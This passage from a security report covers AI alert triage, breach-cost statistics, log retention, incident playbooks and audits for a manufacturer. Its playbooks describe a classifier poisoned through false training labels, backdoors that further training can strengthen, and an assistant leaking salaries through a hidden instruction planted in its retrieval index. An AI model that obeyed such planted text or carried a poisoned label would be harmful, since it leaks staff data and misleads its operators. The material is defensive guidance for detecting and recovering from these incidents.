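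Their own design, AIDA, has one copy of the model propose a verdict, a second challenge it and a third decide. The requirements for closing an alert are stricter than those for passing it on. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and passed 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, which implies about 12 false alarms.

This test was easier than it looks, because two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA did, with no false alarms. The attack was also almost entirely scanning for weaknesses, so the result is little evidence of how well AIDA would detect data theft.

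Newer models can do much better when somebody else has gathered the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 of 100 alerts correctly when given a recording of the relevant network traffic. Half of the alerts were real, and the model wrongly escalated four of the 50 false ones. At that rate, a centre with 24,000 alerts a day would still have about 1,900 false alarms.

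*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports that customers confirmed 80.1 per cent of the 1,088 alerts they graded from Microsoft's investigation agent. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that use the product, so the alerts that customers chose to grade may not be typical. The figure measures precision, so it does not account for attacks that the agent missed.

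*ADR* (2026) reports on a deployed detector that monitors AI agents. Of the sessions sent to analysts, 34 per cent were real incidents, most often exposed credentials, and 49 per cent were false alarms. The rest were mainly the company's own security tests.

The manufacturer should let a model summarise and rank alerts, but allow it to close only those that a fixed rule has marked as low risk. An analyst should also reread a random sample of closed alerts every week to estimate how many thefts the model has dismissed.

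### IBM's comparison of breach costs

Companies often justify spending on such tools with IBM's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million and the average saving from AI and automation at $1.93 million. The saving is for organisations that used these tools extensively, compared with those that did not (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). One in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, and these cost about $6 million each.

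IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large saving. The bigger problem is that the organisations chose whether to use AI, and those that did may differ in other ways. Suppose that a breach costs a well-run company $4 million and a badly run one $7.2 million, and that AI makes no difference. If 80 per cent of the AI users are well run but only 20 per cent of the others are, a breach costs the AI users $4.64 million on average and the others $6.56 million. AI would appear to save $1.92 million only because more of its users are well run.

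The study also includes only organisations that had a breach. If AI prevents many small breaches, the remaining ones will be larger on average, and the comparison will understate the benefit. Because IBM groups AI with automation, part of any real saving may come from simple scripts, such as one that locks an account after a suspicious login.

The higher cost of AI-enabled attacks is similarly hard to interpret. SecureWorld reports that 62 per cent of these attacks hit critical infrastructure and that financial services, where the average breach cost $6.3 million, were among the main targets. The extra million dollars may partly reflect who the victims were. A company could get better evidence of whether a tool speeds up detection by introducing it at randomly chosen sites first, then comparing how quickly sites with and without it detect planted incidents.

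### Logs that will still be useful

Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, writes that the US cybersecurity agency wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs during an attack. That depends partly on how long they keep them. In IBM's study, organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days will often have lost the records from the start of the incident.

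The manufacturer should keep its logs for at least a year, on a system that cannot be edited by the administrators whose actions are logged. The logs should identify files by number and hash where possible, because an attacker could steal payroll data from a log that quotes it.

Every incident response begins by stopping further harm, saving the evidence and naming one person to lead. The remaining steps depend on what went wrong.

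### A mislabelled batch

Suppose a faulty update makes the classifier label 3,000 drawings Public over a weekend.

- **Log beforehand:** each file's hash, its old and new labels, the score, the threshold, the model version and the time.
- **Find what it affected:** Staff list every file that the faulty version labelled, then search for copies and for AI answers that inherited the wrong label. Mail, download and DLP logs show which of these left the company.
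- **Undo:** Staff first restrict all 3,000 files, then restore the previous version, run the files through it again and check every label that differs. They can correct labels and encrypt the files, but encryption has no effect on copies that somebody has already sent outside.

The search should cover files classified too strictly as well as those classified too loosely. The same fault may have locked colleagues out of harmless files, and they may have made unlabelled copies to get on with their work.

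### An upload to an outside service

In IBM's study, incidents involving AI tools that the employer had not approved more than doubled to 43 per cent of security incidents, Cybersecurity Dive reports. One such incident could be a technician pasting a service report into a personal chatbot account.

- **Log beforehand:** the employee, the computer, the destination, the file's hash and label, and the time.
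- **Find what it affected:** Staff search for other uploads by the same person and for uploads by anyone else to the same service. They should also ask the technician for the conversation, since pasted text often leaves no file record. People answer more honestly if they don't expect punishment for reporting a mistake.
- **Undo:** The technician deletes the conversation, and the company asks the provider to confirm deletion in writing and to say whether it used the text for training. Staff replace any password in the report immediately, without waiting for the reply. They can't replace a customer's name or medical details.

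If the text contains personal data, legal deadlines may apply. In the EU, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### A poisoned model

Suppose staff discover false labels in the training set for the document classifier.

- **Log beforehand:** the signed datasets and provenance records described earlier, with the name of whoever supplied or changed each label. For public data, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, so that developers can check whether a reported attack affects them.
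- **Find what it affected:** Staff identify the first dataset version that contains the false labels, then list every model trained on that version or a later one, including models built on those models. They also list all the files that these models labelled.
- **Undo:** The company returns to a model from before the first false label, runs the affected files through it again and has people check the differences. It cannot retrieve drawings that left while the poisoned model was labelling them Public.

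The older model may miss newer kinds of document, so staff should review more files by hand until a clean replacement is ready.

### An assistant that disclosed data

Suppose the company's assistant quotes a salary list to an apprentice.

- **Log beforehand:** the user, the question, the passages in the model's input, the permissions at that moment, any tool calls, and the recipient of the answer.
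- **Find what it affected:** Staff search for every answer whose input contained a passage from the list, because other people may have received it without reporting it. They then establish whether the cause was a wrong permission, a software fault or a hidden instruction. In the last case, they search the whole index for similar text.
- **Undo:** They correct the permission or remove the hostile document, update the index and delete saved answers. The apprentice still knows the salaries.

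A company that relies on a provider's assistant may not have these records itself. After the Copilot fault, for example, a company would have needed a log of retrieved emails to identify the Confidential messages Copilot had summarised. Contracts should therefore require the provider to supply such logs after an incident.

Official guidance on incidents like these is still incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists future work on evidence collection, a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users, and an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general incident guidelines.

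### Why deletion does not reach the weights

If a payroll file has entered a training set, staff can delete the file, but the trained model stays exactly as it was. They also can't simply subtract the file's contribution. Take a model with one weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and let each training step move it halfway towards a record's value *x*:

new *w* = *w* + 0.5 × (*x* − *w*)

A payroll record with the value 10 moves the weight to 5, and a harmless record with the value 2 then moves it to 3.5. Without the payroll record, the weight would have ended at 1. If staff subtract the 5 that the payroll record added, they get −1.5 instead of 1, because the second step depended on the result of the first. A real model has billions of weights and many thousands of such steps.

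**Retraining** without the record removes its influence if no copy remains in the data or the base model, but it takes more computation than any other remedy. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them. This made retraining 4.63 times faster on a dataset of shopping records but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection.

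**Rollback** restores a version of the model saved before the record entered training. It is quick and equally thorough, but the company loses everything the model has learned since. If the record was in the first training set, there is no earlier version to restore.

**Unlearning** adjusts a trained model's weights to remove the record's influence, for example by training the model to assign the unwanted text a lower probability. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods in *MUSE* on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced word-for-word recall, but only one avoided severe leakage about which texts were in the training data. The methods often made the models less useful in general, and they worked poorly when removal requests were repeated.

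Unlearned information can also return. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83 per cent after compression to four bits per weight, a common way to make models smaller. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding them during compression often cancelled the change.

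These tests date from 2024, and newer methods may do better. Unlearning is at most a stopgap until a method passes tests on the exact compressed model that a company runs. The same goes for further training on clean data, which weakened backdoors in some of the poisoning experiments described earlier and strengthened them in others.

The manufacturer has an easier solution because it only fine-tunes existing models. If it uses LoRA, which TorchSight also uses, the changes from fine-tuning are stored in a small separate file. Staff can delete that file and train a new one from the cleaned data without changing the base model.

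### How an auditor checks the controls

A written policy shows what a company intends, so an auditor should test what its systems actually do. For the manufacturer, an audit could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the official list of AI systems with payment records and network logs, which may reveal tools that are not on the list.
2. Draw a random sample of files and have two people label them without seeing the existing labels. If none of 60 labels is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 5 per cent.
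3. Log in under several job roles and ask the assistant about planted documents.
4. Choose a model in use and trace it back to its signed training set. Then choose a deleted record and look for it in the index, the backups and the training data of current models.
5. Have staff restore the last good version of a model during an exercise, and time them.
6. Reread a sample of the alerts that the triage model closed.

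The auditor then compares the findings with a published standard. Of the three discussed here, only ETSI's EN 304 223 is final. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to do the same. A separate document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance.

An auditor using the ETSI standard has to distinguish requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". The standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse those logs, so a company could meet every requirement without ever reading them. It also requires operators to create and test an incident plan, but only recommends that they make sure they can restore a known good state. The standard sets no limit on labelling errors, so the auditor needs the company's own acceptance figures.

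NIST's Cyber AI Profile is still a draft. Megas and colleagues published a preliminary version in December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned an initial public draft for 2026, but in November the project page, which now calls the profile the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists consistent terminology and the Profile's stability over time among the themes participants raised.

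The overlays are at an even earlier stage. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's finished catalogue of security controls, for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including assistants, predictive models and agents. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models, but no complete overlay.

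On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The renaming did not change the controls.

The table matches the auditor's tests to all three. The second column uses the headings of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework because the Profile follows that Framework's outcomes. The third column uses existing SP 800-53 controls because the overlays are unfinished. Neither NIST nor ETSI has published this mapping, and it may need to change once the Profile and overlays are final.

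| Test | Draft Profile | SP 800-53 | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of AI systems | Identify: asset management | CM-8, component inventory | 5.2.1-1 |
| Correct labels | Protect: data security | AC-16, security attributes | 5.1.2-5 (use suits the data's sensitivity) |
| Planted documents | Protect: access control | AC-3, access enforcement; AC-6, least privilege | 5.1.2-6, 5.2.2-1 |
| Origin of training data and models | Govern: supply chain | SR-4, provenance; SI-7, integrity | 5.2.1-2, 5.2.4-2 |
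| Logs and closed alerts | Detect: monitoring and analysis | AU-6, log review; SI-4, monitoring | 5.4.2-1, 5.4.2-2 |
| Incident exercise and rollback | Respond and Recover | IR-3, response testing; CP-10, recovery | 5.2.2-5, 5.2.1-3.1 |
| Deletion of data | Identify: asset management | SI-12, retention; MP-6, sanitisation | 5.5.1-2 (when a system is retired) |

Since the renaming in October, "SI" has had two meanings. In control numbers such as SI-4, it still stands for "System and Information Integrity", but in NIST's new titles it means "Super Intelligence". Auditors should therefore write out both terms in their reports and give the version and date of every draft they use.
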